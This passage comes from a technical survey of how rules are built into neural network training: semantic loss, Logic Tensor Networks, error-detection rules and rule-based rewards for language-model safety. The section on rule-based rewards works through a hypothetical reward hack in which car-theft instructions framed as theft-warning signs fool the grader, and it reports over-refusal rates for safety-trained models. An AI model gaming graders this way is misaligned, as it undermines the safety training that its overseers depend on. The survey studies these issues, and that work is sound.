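The filters were unlabelled, so Ngan and colleagues trained a second network to locate nine anatomical regions and checked where each filter responded. Of the five filters the tree used, two responded to the right collarbone and one to no identifiable region. A medical professional removed these three and added two filters for the left and right hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs. The edited rules were 94.8 per cent accurate. If both rule sets were scored on the same 400 training images, the edited rules classified only one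 more correctly, so the result mainly shows that the edit did not reduce accuracy.

The student then trained on the edited tree's answers instead of the true labels. The smallest version had four filters in its last convolutional layer instead of 512, which made it almost 90 per cent smaller. It classified 93.8 per cent of the training images correctly, and 74 of the 80 validation images (92.5 per cent). Students of every other size got 74 or 75 right, as did a student whose teacher used only the filter for the upper part of the chest between the lungs. Eighty images are too few to show whether the rest of the edited rules made any difference. Ngan and colleagues had not yet tested the students on X-rays unlike those in the training data.

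Students trained by inaccurate teachers were also inaccurate. When the teacher relied on a filter that did not correspond to a specific anatomical region and was right only 55.8 per cent of the time, its student scored 55 per cent on the validation images.

It is also unclear whether the student uses the regions the expert chose. It receives the whole X-ray and learns only to match the tree's answers. If the area around the collarbone helps predict those answers, the student can learn to rely on it again. To find out whether the student uses the reasons the expert approved in the tree, one would have to extract rules from the student.

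### A penalty for breaking the rule

The most direct way to train a network on a rule is to add a term to its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived such a term from the probability that the rule holds. If α is the rule and pᵢ is the network's probability for proposition i, the semantic loss is, up to a constant factor,

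L(α, p) = −ln Σ ∏ pᵢ ∏ (1 − pᵢ)

The sum runs over every combination of truth values that satisfies the rule α. For each combination, the first product covers the true propositions and the second covers the false ones. The sum is therefore the probability of satisfying the rule if a separate weighted coin toss decides each proposition. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

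The driving model gives red 0.6, pedestrian 0.1 and stop 0.4. Its rule, "if red or pedestrian, then stop", allows five of the eight combinations, so it is quicker to work out the probability of a violation. The probability that neither red nor pedestrian is true is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which leaves 0.64 for at least one of them. The probability of not stopping is 0.6. The rule therefore holds with probability

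1 − 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.616

and the loss is −ln 0.616 ≈ 0.48.

Training moves the estimates in whichever direction raises the rule's probability, which is currently 0.616. The derivative of this probability with respect to "stop" is +0.64, so a small increase in "stop" raises it by 0.64 times as much. For "red" the derivative is −0.9 × 0.6 = −0.54, and for "pedestrian" it is −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24. Lowering "red" therefore reduces the loss almost as much as raising "stop" by the same small amount. If we move each estimate by a tenth of its derivative, "stop" rises to 0.464, "red" falls to 0.546, "pedestrian" falls to 0.076, and the rule's probability rises to about 0.69. Part of that increase comes from the network becoming worse at reporting a red light.

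The problem gets worse when the network is less confident that the light is red. If "red" starts at 0.4, the derivative for "stop" drops to 0.46 while the one for "red" stays at −0.54, so lowering "red" reduces the loss faster than raising "stop". Labels for the lights would counteract this, because lowering "red" for a red light would then increase the ordinary loss. Without them, the network may satisfy the rule with the wrong concepts.

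Xu and colleagues multiply the semantic loss by a chosen weight w and add it to the existing loss. They prove that their formula is the only one, up to a constant factor, that meets a short list of requirements. For example, making a rule stricter must never reduce the loss, so two rules with the same meaning always give the same loss. The sum can be slow to compute because the number of satisfying combinations can grow exponentially with the number of propositions. Complicated rules therefore need specialised reasoning software.

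In one experiment, the rule was that each image of a handwritten digit belongs to exactly one of ten classes, which applies to unlabelled images too. With 100 labelled images and a large number of unlabelled ones, the semantic loss raised a basic network's accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent. With labels for all the images, the improvement was only 0.02 percentage points. As with KBANN, the rule was useful when labels were scarce. Most of the gain probably came from pushing the network towards confident predictions, because a generic penalty on uncertain predictions, which used no logic, reached 96.3 per cent.

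The rules in such a loss need not come from an expert, and researchers have also retrained models on rules that detect their errors.

### The independence assumption

The products in the semantic loss assume that the propositions are independent given the input. Under this assumption, a network needs only n outputs for n propositions, whereas describing every possible dependence between them takes a probability for each of the 2ⁿ combinations.

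van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that the price is too high. Their example is a network that looks at a traffic light, with the rule that red and green cannot both be on. The rule holds with probability 1 − r × g, where r and g are the probabilities of red and green. This equals 1 only if r or g is exactly zero. The network therefore has to be certain that one particular light is off, even when the image gives no evidence about which. It cannot express the belief "either red or green, equally likely, but never both".

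The driving model has the same problem. Suppose there is no pedestrian, the light is red with probability 0.6, and the car should stop if and only if the light is red. The rule then holds with certainty. But a model with independent outputs can only output 0.6 for red and 0.6 for stop, so the formula gives the rule a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76 and the loss is about 0.27. Training can remove this loss only by raising the probability of stop to 1 or lowering the probability of red to 0.

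van Krieken and colleagues prove that this happens for every rule. With independent outputs, the semantic loss reaches its minimum only when the network is certain about some set of propositions that is enough to make the rule true. They also show that the solutions are often disconnected from one another. In a standard test, the network sees two handwritten digits and learns only their sum. If the sum is 3, then "0 and 3" is one solution and "1 and 2" is another, and the network cannot move gradually between them without increasing the loss. A network that settles on the wrong pair may therefore stay there.

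*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes these conclusions, attributing them to a non-standard definition of the semantic loss that omits negative examples. Its experiments suggest that independence helps learning by avoiding a winner-take-all effect that appears with a more general loss. The paper acknowledges that neurosymbolic learning has other complications.

The reply may be right about how well networks learn in practice, but independent outputs still cannot represent "stop if and only if red" under uncertainty, as the arithmetic above shows. The reply also seems less relevant to a traffic rule if a negative example is an input for which the rule is known to be false, because a traffic rule is supposed to hold in every scene and so provides no such examples. Overconfidence is a serious safety problem because it would leave less information for a monitor that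 checks for uncertain estimates of the light.

### Fuzzy truth values and Logic Tensor Networks

The Logic Tensor Networks framework compiles logical formulas into a training objective without the sum over combinations. It treats each output as a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces the logical connectives with arithmetic. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, and the other connectives can be defined in several ways. If "or" is a + b − ab and "if a then b" is 1 − a + ab, the driving rule gets 0.616, the same as before. If "or" is a + b and "if a then b" is 1 − a + b, both capped at 1, the rule gets 0.7. With a third common choice, it gets 0.4.

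Xu and colleagues point out that the wording of a rule can also matter. If "and" is computed as multiplication and "red" has a truth value of 0.6, then "red and red" has a value of 0.36, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

The framework can also express "for every". De Santis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring*, give the usual formula. If a₁ to aₙ are the truth values of the rule in n cases, the truth value of "the rule holds in every case" is

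1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)^p )^(1/p)

where a larger p puts more emphasis on the worst cases. The loss is 1 minus the combined truth value of all the rules, which one calculates in the same way. Take 1,000 scenes in which the rule holds perfectly in 999 and fails completely in one. With p = 2, the truth value is 1 − √0.001, or about 0.97. In ordinary logic, "the rule holds in every scene" would simply be false.

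De Santis and colleagues used this approach to predict how ongoing cases will end, such as whether a patient with sepsis will go to intensive care. For each dataset, they drew up six rules from past records and experts. On the sepsis data, an ordinary transformer reached 81.5 per cent accuracy, while a Logic Tensor Network reached 80.3 per cent without the rules and 93.2 per cent with them, so the rules account for the gain. On a set of loan applications, accuracy rose from 69.2 per cent for the transformer to 77.0 per cent for the network with rules, but the network reached 75.1 per cent without them.

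De Santis and colleagues put many rule-compliant cases in the test set to see how well models adapt to new requirements. This favours any model that follows the rules, so the improvement on ordinary cases could be much smaller. Models with the semantic loss improved less consistently than the Logic Tensor Networks, but the latter also received some of the rules as extra inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

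### Querying a network and giving it a fairness rule

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez use the same framework to query a trained network and to train it with new rules. A user first checks how true a formula is of the network's behaviour. If the result is unwelcome, the user adds a rule and trains the network further.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez's fairness example summarises their 2021 study of predictions of income, credit risk and reoffending. The study used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output, to find possible unequal treatment. They then added a rule requiring equivalent predictions for members of matched protected and unprotected groups. In the credit case, if the network predicts that a member of one group will default, it should predict the same for a member of the matched group, and vice versa. They report that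 this improved measures of fairness while maintaining predictive performance, but their summary gives no figures.

When the truth values are averaged, the rule only requires both groups to have the same average predicted rate of default. A network can meet that requirement and still refuse credit to the wrong people within each group.

They do give figures for an example with images. To link words such as "stripes" to a network trained on photographs, they collected 150 pictures of each concept and a similar number without it. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the two sets by the network's internal activity. The formula "every striped, horse-like thing is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 images. The network therefore classified a quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with brown stripes, as a zebra.

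Wagner and d'Avila Garcez added the rule that a striped, horse-like thing that is not black and white is not a zebra. After five rounds of further training, the rule's truth value rose from 0.09 to 0.94, where 1 is fully true. The network's "zebra" value for the quagga picture fell to 0.08, while its value for "horse-like and striped" was 0.97. The correction worked on this picture, but they do not report whether accuracy on other animals suffered.

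### Why a penalty guarantees nothing on a new input

A penalty competes with the rest of the loss. Suppose the light is certainly red in some training scene, but the human driver went through it, so the label says "drive". If s is the probability of stopping, the ordinary loss is −ln(1 − s) and the semantic loss is −ln s. With weight w on the rule, the total is smallest at

s = w / (1 + w)

The network learns to stop with a probability of only 0.09 when the weight w is 0.1, and 0.9 when w is 9. No finite weight makes the probability 1. If the rule is wrong or too broad, raising w also makes the network follow it even when correct labels contradict it.

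A penalty of zero means only that the network follows the rule on the training inputs. Two networks can give identical outputs on all of those inputs, and so have equal losses, but give different outputs on a new one. The loss therefore does not indicate which network will break the rule. Applying the rule to unlabelled data covers more inputs, but still a finite number.

Adding correct rules to training may achieve little, as an experiment with poker hands shows. Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini (2022), in *A view to a KILL*, trained a network to name the type of a five-card hand. During training, they added a layer that altered the network's output whenever it conflicted with a rule, to increase the error. They removed the layer after training. The rules came from poker itself and described each type of hand. Overall accuracy rose from 96.2 to 97.8 per cent, and accuracy on straights rose from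 41.5 to 50.9 per cent.

Training the network with the rule for a flush, that all five cards have the same suit, made no difference. With or without the rule, the network recognised 0.2 per cent of flushes, or about four of the 1,996 in the test set, although a person could recognise a flush from the rule alone. Only 54 of the 25,010 training hands were flushes. Magnini and colleagues suggest that the network made little use of suits because almost all the other hands depend only on the ranks of the cards. They add that a rule for a type of hand with no training examples would have no effect at all, and suspect that the same is true of other methods that constrain a network during training.

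A network with a low average penalty can still violate a rule frequently in situations that are rare in the data. This is a serious weakness for safety rules, which often concern such situations. A guarantee requires either proving that the trained network obeys the rule for every relevant input, which is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, or keeping a component that enforces the rule while the system runs.

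## Rules about when the model is wrong

The rules so far have described the task, such as when a car should stop. A rule can also describe the model, for example by identifying cases where its answers tend to be wrong. Applying such a rule requires only the model's answer and some other information about the case.

### A program that summarised its own rules

An early version of this idea dealt with a rule-based program instead of a neural network. *Meta-Level Knowledge* (Davis and Buchanan, 1984), a book chapter that expands a 1977 conference paper, describes TEIRESIAS, which helped experts add rules to an advice-giving system. TEIRESIAS grouped the existing rules by conclusion and identified which facts usually appeared together in each group's rules. Davis and Buchanan called these summaries rule models.

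In one example, an expert adds a rule that recommends high-technology investments to clients who pay 50 per cent income tax and follow the market carefully. TEIRESIAS finds that most rules that include those two facts also include the client's investment experience, so it suggests adding the condition "experience is moderate", taking the value "moderate" from the case the expert is working on. After the new rule is added, TEIRESIAS recomputes the summary and uses it to guide the next addition.

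A rule model describes what the rules usually look like, but it doesn't measure whether they are true. If the existing rules all leave out an important fact, TEIRESIAS will never suggest it. Later methods for neural networks have better evidence because they learn from a record of the network's right and wrong answers.

### Detection rules and correction rules

*Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) introduced error detecting and correcting rules (EDCR). The method starts from a trained classifier and a list of metacognitive conditions. Each condition is a fact about the environment, sensor, model or data that may make the model wrong, such as "a second model disagrees".

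Shakarian and colleagues illustrate the rules with a model that labels cars by make and country. Suppose it gives one car the labels "toyota" and "us". These conflict, so the label "us" can serve as a condition for doubting "toyota". In general, a detection rule for a class α has the form

pred(α) ∧ (c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₖ) → error

or "if the model predicts α and at least one of these conditions holds, the prediction is wrong". A correction rule supplies a new label β:

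(c₁ ∧ pred(α₁)) ∨ (c₂ ∧ pred(α₂)) ∨ … → β

Each bracket pairs a condition with an original prediction. In the example, the pair "us" and "toyota" could lead to the new label "dodge". Xi and colleagues apply the detection rules first and relabel only the predictions those rules withdrew.

People write the list of possible conditions, and an algorithm selects which ones to include in each rule. The algorithm needs cases with known answers, usually the model's own training data. It has to balance precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. Withdrawing predictions can raise precision but cannot raise recall.

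Xi and colleagues therefore set a limit, ε, on how far recall may fall. If the data contain 100 real Toyotas and ε is 0.05, the rule may withdraw at most five correct "toyota" predictions. The algorithm repeatedly adds the condition that catches the most additional errors without exceeding the limit, and stops when no remaining condition fits. This can miss the best combination, but conditions overlap, so each one catches fewer new errors as the list grows. For problems with this structure, researchers have proven bounds on how far step-by-step selection can fall short of the best result.

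### What withholding does to precision and recall

For a given class, let P be the model's precision, f the share of its predictions that a condition flags, and e the share of the flagged predictions that are wrong. Shakarian and colleagues prove that withdrawing the flagged predictions changes precision by

f / (1 − f) × (e − (1 − P))

Suppose the model predicts "toyota" 100 times and is right 80 times. A condition flags 10 of these predictions, of which 6 are wrong. Then f is 0.1, e is 0.6 and P is 0.8, so the change in precision is 1/9 × (0.6 − 0.2), or about 0.044. Counting gives the same result, because 76 of the remaining 90 predictions are right and precision rises from 80 to about 84.4 per cent. The condition also removes 4 of the 80 correct predictions, so recall falls by one twentieth of its value. If there were 100 Toyotas in the data, recall would fall from 80 to 76 per cent.

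The formula also shows that withholding the flagged predictions raises precision if and only if e is greater than 1 − P, meaning that they are wrong more often than the model's predictions of that class in general. This is because removing a below-average group always raises the average of the rest. Unlike the semantic loss, this result doesn't assume independence.

This test is also easy to pass. Suppose another condition flags 20 of the 100 predictions and only 5 of them are wrong. That is 25 per cent of the flagged predictions, compared with 20 per cent of all predictions, so precision rises, but only to 81.25 per cent. The model also loses 15 correct predictions, nearly a fifth of its recall. A claim that a rule improves precision therefore means little unless the loss of recall is also reported.

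Researchers often combine precision and recall in the F1 score, their harmonic mean. With 100 real Toyotas, the first condition leaves F1 at 0.8 because the gain in precision offsets the loss of recall. The rule's value then depends on whether a wrong label does more harm than a missing one.

### Why correcting is harder than detecting

Relabelling could recover some of the lost recall, but a good detection rule does not guarantee a good replacement label. Suppose the ten flagged cars, all labelled "toyota", are four Toyotas, three Dodges and three Fords. Flagging them is justified because the label is wrong for six. But changing all ten labels to "dodge" or "ford" would make only three correct instead of four.

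Shakarian and colleagues also prove that relabelling cannot raise the new class's precision unless the new label is right more often for the relabelled cases than for those that already have it. If the model had made 100 "dodge" predictions and 80 were right, adding the ten cars would lower precision for "dodge" from 80 per cent to about 75 per cent (83 out of 110). The theorem does not cover overall accuracy. If all six of the mislabelled cars were Dodges, precision for "dodge" would still fall, to about 78 per cent, but six of the ten labels would be right instead of four.

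Xi and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they classified GPS tracks as walking, cycling, bus, car or train. They took their conditions from separate yes-or-no classifiers for each class and from a check for speeds above the maximum in the training data. They also kept the training and test tracks fully separate, because earlier studies had let pieces of the same journey appear in both.

The detection rules caught 98.2 per cent of a convolutional network's errors, and 98.7 per cent of the predictions they flagged were wrong. For LRCN, the leading model at the time, they caught 78.0 per cent of errors, and 99.6 per cent of flagged predictions were wrong. Yet applying both kinds of rule raised LRCN's accuracy only from 74.7 to 76.0 per cent and left the convolutional network's unchanged at 75.5 per cent.

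This is a surprisingly small gain. When a label is wrong, only four others are possible, so for each predicted class, the most common correct label must account for at least a quarter of the errors. If the detection figures apply to the same test data, always choosing that label would have raised the convolutional network's accuracy by about six percentage points. The gain may have been small because the algorithm was too cautious. It discards any pair of condition and prediction unless the new label is right more often than the model's existing predictions of that class, even if relabelling would improve overall accuracy.

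Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise warn that accurate error detection can worsen overall performance if the system has no good way to reassign labels. They add that a model used to trigger corrections can itself be wrong, and call for research on how such failures affect the whole system.

### Recovering constraints from a model's mistakes

*Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* applies detection rules to images with two labels, one general and one specific. In one set of 9,444 pictures of military vehicles, "tank" is a general label and "T-14" a specific one. The algorithm is given no information about which labels belong together. The conditions in its rules are the model's label at the other level and the outputs of additional classifiers. It can therefore learn from the model's errors that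 "tank" is suspect whenever the specific label is not a type of tank.

Xi and colleagues had selected conditions to improve the precision of each class. The image study instead selects them to maximise the F1 score for detecting errors, which is

2 × errors caught / (predictions flagged + all errors)

In the Toyota example this is 2 × 6 / (10 + 20), or 0.4. The new objective raised the error F1 from 82.6 to 83.2 per cent for the military vehicles, from 72.8 to 77.8 per cent for a 50-class subset of ImageNet, and from 46.5 to 65.8 per cent for 36 classes from OpenImage. A neural network trained to detect errors scored 80.2, 69.0 and 63.7 per cent on the same three datasets.

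The researchers also used the learned rules about incompatible labels as training constraints. They added these rules to the loss with Logic Tensor Networks and compared the resulting model with the original.

| Images | Specific label correct | General label correct | Images with incompatible labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 54.4% → 62.4% | 77.2% → 82.2% | 126 → 87 of 1,621 |
| ImageNet subset | 85.8% → 86.3% | 93.5% → 93.6% | 25 → 22 of 2,100 |
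| OpenImage subset | 57.7% → 60.1% | 90.2% → 91.2% | 362 → 208 of 12,002 |

The improvement is substantial for the military vehicles but tiny for ImageNet, with about 11 more correct specific labels and one more correct general label. Some of the gain may come from other changes to the training. Still, the experiment took rules from the model's errors and fed them back into its training without an expert having to write down which labels conflict.

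Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Metacognitive AI* that methods that add the rules to the loss generally do not count as metacognition, because the logic is then just one more training criterion. The rules act only as a penalty, so the retrained model can still break them, as it did for 87 military vehicles.

### Flagging a language model's equations

*Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) uses detection rules to decide when to send a cheap language model's output to a stronger, more expensive one. The cheap model, Phi-3, translates a word problem into equations, and ordinary algebra software solves them. If a rule flags the equations, the system sends them to the stronger model with a description of the suspected fault.

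Some conditions depend on how complicated the equations are, such as whether the number of equations falls within a certain range. Others depend on how much Phi-3's answers vary when it attempts the same problem ten times. An expert writes the candidate conditions, and the algorithm uses problems with known answers to select the useful ones. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 100 such problems are enough.

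They tested the system on two sets of word problems, DRAW-1K and GSM-8K. CRITIC, an earlier method, sends every problem back for revision.

| Method | Accuracy on DRAW-1K | Accuracy on GSM-8K |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | 75.2% | 52.2% |
| Phi-3, with flagged answers sent to GPT-4o | 85.7% (36% sent) | 74.4% (43% sent) |
| Phi-3, with every answer sent to GPT-4o by CRITIC | 91.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 91.6% | 84.4% |

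The rules chose which answers to send to GPT-4o much better than chance. Sending a random 36 per cent of the DRAW-1K answers should give an accuracy of about 81 per cent, and sending a random 43 per cent of the GSM-8K answers should give about 66 per cent. But the system still missed many errors, and using GPT-4o from the start was more accurate. The benefit is a lower cost, which depends on how much it costs to run Phi-3 ten times per problem. Yang and colleagues chose ε after comparing results for different values, so the reported balance of cost and accuracy may be slightly optimistic.

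A condition that predicts errors does not necessarily explain them. Long systems of equations may be wrong more often because they come from harder problems. The stronger model still receives advice such as "Reduce the number of equations in the system", which would be harmful if the problem needs them all. Yang and colleagues report that the stronger model rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

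### Withholding as a limit on scope

A detection rule without a correction rule changes the model's label to "unknown". This narrows the learner's scope. In the Toyota example, it reduces the number of predictions from 100 to 90. This is a hard constraint because a flagged label never takes effect, however confident the model is. The remaining labels can still be wrong, as 14 of the 90 are in this example.

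Something else must then handle the other ten cases. Wei and colleagues describe a function g that selects either the main model f or an alternative h for each input. With the language models, h was a stronger model, but it could also be a person or a simple default, such as slowing the car down.

Withholding a label can be dangerous if the default is poor. Suppose a car follows the rule "if red or pedestrian, then stop". If a detection rule withdraws the label "pedestrian" and the car treats the missing label as "no pedestrian", the rule won't make it stop unless the light is red. On a street with many false alarms, precision would improve, but the car would be more likely to hit someone. The car should therefore treat "unknown" as a possible pedestrian. Xi and colleagues suggest setting the limit ε separately for each class, and lower where recall matters more, which seems essential for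 pedestrians.

### When the data change

The precision theorem holds for any set of cases, but an engineer has to estimate its quantities from data, and they can change after deployment. A rule can then start to lower precision even though it is as accurate as before. Suppose the precision of the "toyota" predictions falls from 80 to 35 per cent in fog, while the predictions the rule flags are still wrong 60 per cent of the time. The flagged predictions are now correct more often than the average prediction, so withdrawing 10 out of 100 leaves 31 correct out of 90 and lowers precision slightly, to 34.4 per cent.

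Shakarian and colleagues call a condition distribution-invariant if, under every distribution in a specified set, the model's precision when the condition holds is no higher than its overall precision. They suggest that contradictions between labels qualify. This is plausible, but a contradiction proves only that at least one label is wrong. If "toyota" and "us" conflict mainly because the model often gets countries wrong, "toyota" may be right more often than usual in those cases, and withdrawing it would lower precision. The two labels can't both be right, so their precisions in these cases add up to at most 100 per cent. If each label is normally right more than half the time, at least one must do worse than usual, but logic alone does not determine which.

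Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, tested rules for detecting a model's errors on simulated drone images. They trained six object detectors, one each for clear weather, rain, snow, fog, dust and falling maple leaves, and learned the rules from the same training data. One condition used in the rules was that a pedestrian and a vehicle overlap in the image. The detectors' precision was between 73 and 76 per cent in familiar weather, but between 16 and 46 per cent on the hardest of three test sets with mixed weather.

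Discarding the flagged detections in that test set raised the clear-weather model's precision from 16 to 54 per cent, while its recall fell only from 14 to 13 per cent. The snow and dust models each gained three percentage points of precision. Precision and recall did not change for the other three models, so the rules apparently removed almost nothing. Those three models showed no change on the other two test sets either. The clear-weather model still misses 87 per cent of the objects, and discarding detections cannot recover them.

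Using several models can recover some of this recall. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) gave each of the six weather models its own detection rules. An optimisation program then chose which classes to trust from which models, to label as many objects as possible while keeping conflicting labels below a set rate. Across 15 test sets, F1 was on average 13.6 per cent higher, in relative terms, than for the best single model. On the worst set it was still only 0.21, up from 0.18, and every method generally did worse as the weather became more severe. The experiment also used the objects' true positions to match detections from different models, and these would not be available in a new place.

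The information needed to check a rule's conditions may also be unavailable. Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* that checking whether a pedestrian is standing on a street requires a map of which parts of the image are street. They replace such hand-written conditions with one learned from the numbers each model uses internally to represent an object. If an object's numbers are far from those of the training examples for its predicted class, they treat the prediction as suspect. This removes the need for a map, but what counts as suspect still depends on the errors each model made on its training data.

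Xi and colleagues also tested new classes by leaving walking and driving out of the training data and including them in the test. Rules learned from the reduced data could not assign either label, but accuracy still rose by 6.4 to 8.5 per cent. Xi and colleagues attribute this to detection, which presumably means the score gave credit for recognising wrong predictions. When they added 20 per cent of the samples from the missing classes to the data for learning the rules, accuracy reached 65 per cent for all three networks, an improvement of 17 to 18 per cent. The networks did not change, but somebody had to label the new samples, and the rules needed revision after deployment.

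## Turning propositions into a reward for language models

A penalty in supervised training needs an output that a formula can use directly, such as a probability for "stop". A language model produces text, which isn't labeled "polite" or "refuses the request". Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a number for each finished reply. To train on written rules, engineers have a second model judge each proposition about the reply, then combine the judgments into a score.

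### Rule Based Rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to earn high scores from it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with this method at OpenAI. Some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Fixing such a problem, or changing the safety policy, often requires collecting new labels.

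Their alternative starts from a written policy that assigns each request a type of response: comply, refuse briefly, or decline with empathy, as when someone asks about methods of self-harm. The propositions are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Another language model, the grader, reads the conversation with a description of the policy and must answer yes or no. The probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" are used to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true.

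Rules then sort replies into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed content". A refusal is ideal for a request for malware and unacceptable for a harmless question. To get the probability of a class, one multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescales the results so that the five classes add up to 1. Like the semantic loss, this treats the propositions as independent. The propositions and classes together give between 18 and 23 features for each type of response, and the total reward for a reply c to a prompt p is

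R_total(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

where R_rm is the score from the existing reward model, φᵢ is the value of feature i, and wᵢ is its weight.

To fit the weights, a language model writes several replies of known quality to each prompt. For a request that calls for a brief refusal, these are one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with disallowed content. For each pair in which reply a should rank above reply b, the loss is

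max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

which is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. With so few weights, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

In an invented example with three propositions, someone asks for help breaking into a car, and the weights are 2 for "refuses", −1.5 for "judgmental" and −2.5 for "gives instructions".

| Reply | Refuses | Judgmental | Gives instructions | Reward model | Rules | Total |
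|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Instructions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

On its own, the reward model scores the instructions highest because it was trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. Adding the rules reverses the order. Each reply now scores more than 1 above the next, so the loss is zero.

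This ranking is still a soft constraint. If the reward model scored the instructions 4.2 instead of 1.6, their total would be 2.0 and they would rank above the polite refusal. The grader can also be wrong. Suppose a reply opens with an apology and then gives the same instructions as "signs that someone is stealing your car". If the grader puts "refuses" at 0.9, "judgmental" at 0.1 and "gives instructions" at only 0.2, the rules contribute 1.15. With 1.4 from the reward model, the total is 2.55, the highest so far, and training will make such replies more common. This is called reward hacking, where a model gains reward without the intended behaviour.

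Grader quality therefore matters. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 replies by hand and used them to refine the grader's instructions. Average accuracy on this set ranged from 44 per cent for the smallest grader, worse than chance, to 94 per cent for the largest. Models trained with smaller graders were about as safe as those trained with larger ones but refused more harmless requests.

### The comparison with human labels

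Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large model: one trained only for helpfulness, one that also used human safety labels, and one that used the rules instead of those labels. The first three columns of figures come from a blind evaluation by members of the research team, and F1 combines the first two. For the last column, Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, scored the models' responses to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

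| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 | WildChat replies rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

The model trained with rules had the highest F1, a measure that weights needless refusals and unsafe replies equally. On the WildChat prompts, it gave about four times as many unsafe replies as the model trained with human labels, so someone who cares mainly about preventing harm could reasonably choose the human labels. The rule-trained model's F1 lead over the helpfulness-only model is also small, at 1.3 points with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

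The human-label baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. Its first version refused every safe request in the evaluation, because only a third of the labelled data for safe prompts contained an example of a bad refusal. The researchers added such examples and retrained it, but some of the remaining over-refusal may come from how they collected the labels. Still, the need for this fix supports one of their arguments for rules. A rule against refusing harmless requests penalises every such refusal the grader recognises, even if the labelled data contains no examples of one.

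### AutoRule

In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) extract rules from people's or models' preferences instead of writing them by hand. They show a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, two replies and tell it which one was preferred. The model explains the preference step by step, then turns each explanation into general statements that a judge could check. Finally, it merges duplicates, which leaves 1 to 2 per cent of the statements. From 256 comparisons in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model supplied the preferences, this produced 25 rules, including "Validate answers against provided context and avoid unsupported extrapolation."

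DeepSeek-R1 is given the winner before it explains the choice, so its explanation is a plausible reason but not necessarily the actual one. Wang and Xiong therefore checked each rule on 1,024 new comparisons. When a rule favoured one reply, that reply was the winner in 67 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the rule. The two rules about brevity agreed least with the preferences.

During training, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, decides whether a reply satisfies each rule. A rule that does not apply counts as satisfied. If sᵢ is 1 for a satisfied rule and 0 otherwise, the reward from K rules is the share satisfied:

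r = (1/K) Σ sᵢ

Wang and Xiong multiply this share by 10 to put it on a similar scale to the reward model's score, then add the two. With 25 rules, each is worth 0.4 points. Unlike OpenAI's fitted weights, this equal weighting makes a rule against unsupported claims worth as much as one about vivid sensory details.

They trained Llama-3-8B with this reward and compared it with models trained with the same reward model without rules. The largest improvement was on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and the score corrects for answer length. The win rate was 21.6 per cent, against 16.8 per cent for the best baseline. On UltraFeedback itself, the win rate over the starting model rose only from 76.1 to 77.2 per cent. With rules from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, the score on 40 held-out questions rose from 7.38 to 7.83 for the second turn but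 fell from 7.98 to 7.88 for the first.

The extracted rules may not be the main reason for the AlpacaEval result. Wang and Xiong also instructed the judge to accept a reply only if it satisfied the rule concisely. Without that condition, the win rate fell to 16.5 per cent, or 14.5 per cent if they also removed the scaling, both below the best baseline. Wang and Xiong added the condition themselves, and the preferences supported brevity less than anything else on the list. The condition probably helps because the benchmark corrects for length. An experiment that rewarded conciseness alone would show how much the 25 rules add, but Wang and Xiong do not report one.

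The source of the rules made a smaller difference. Rules from DeepSeek-R1's final justifications, which are shorter and more general than its reasoning, gave a win rate of 19.7 per cent.

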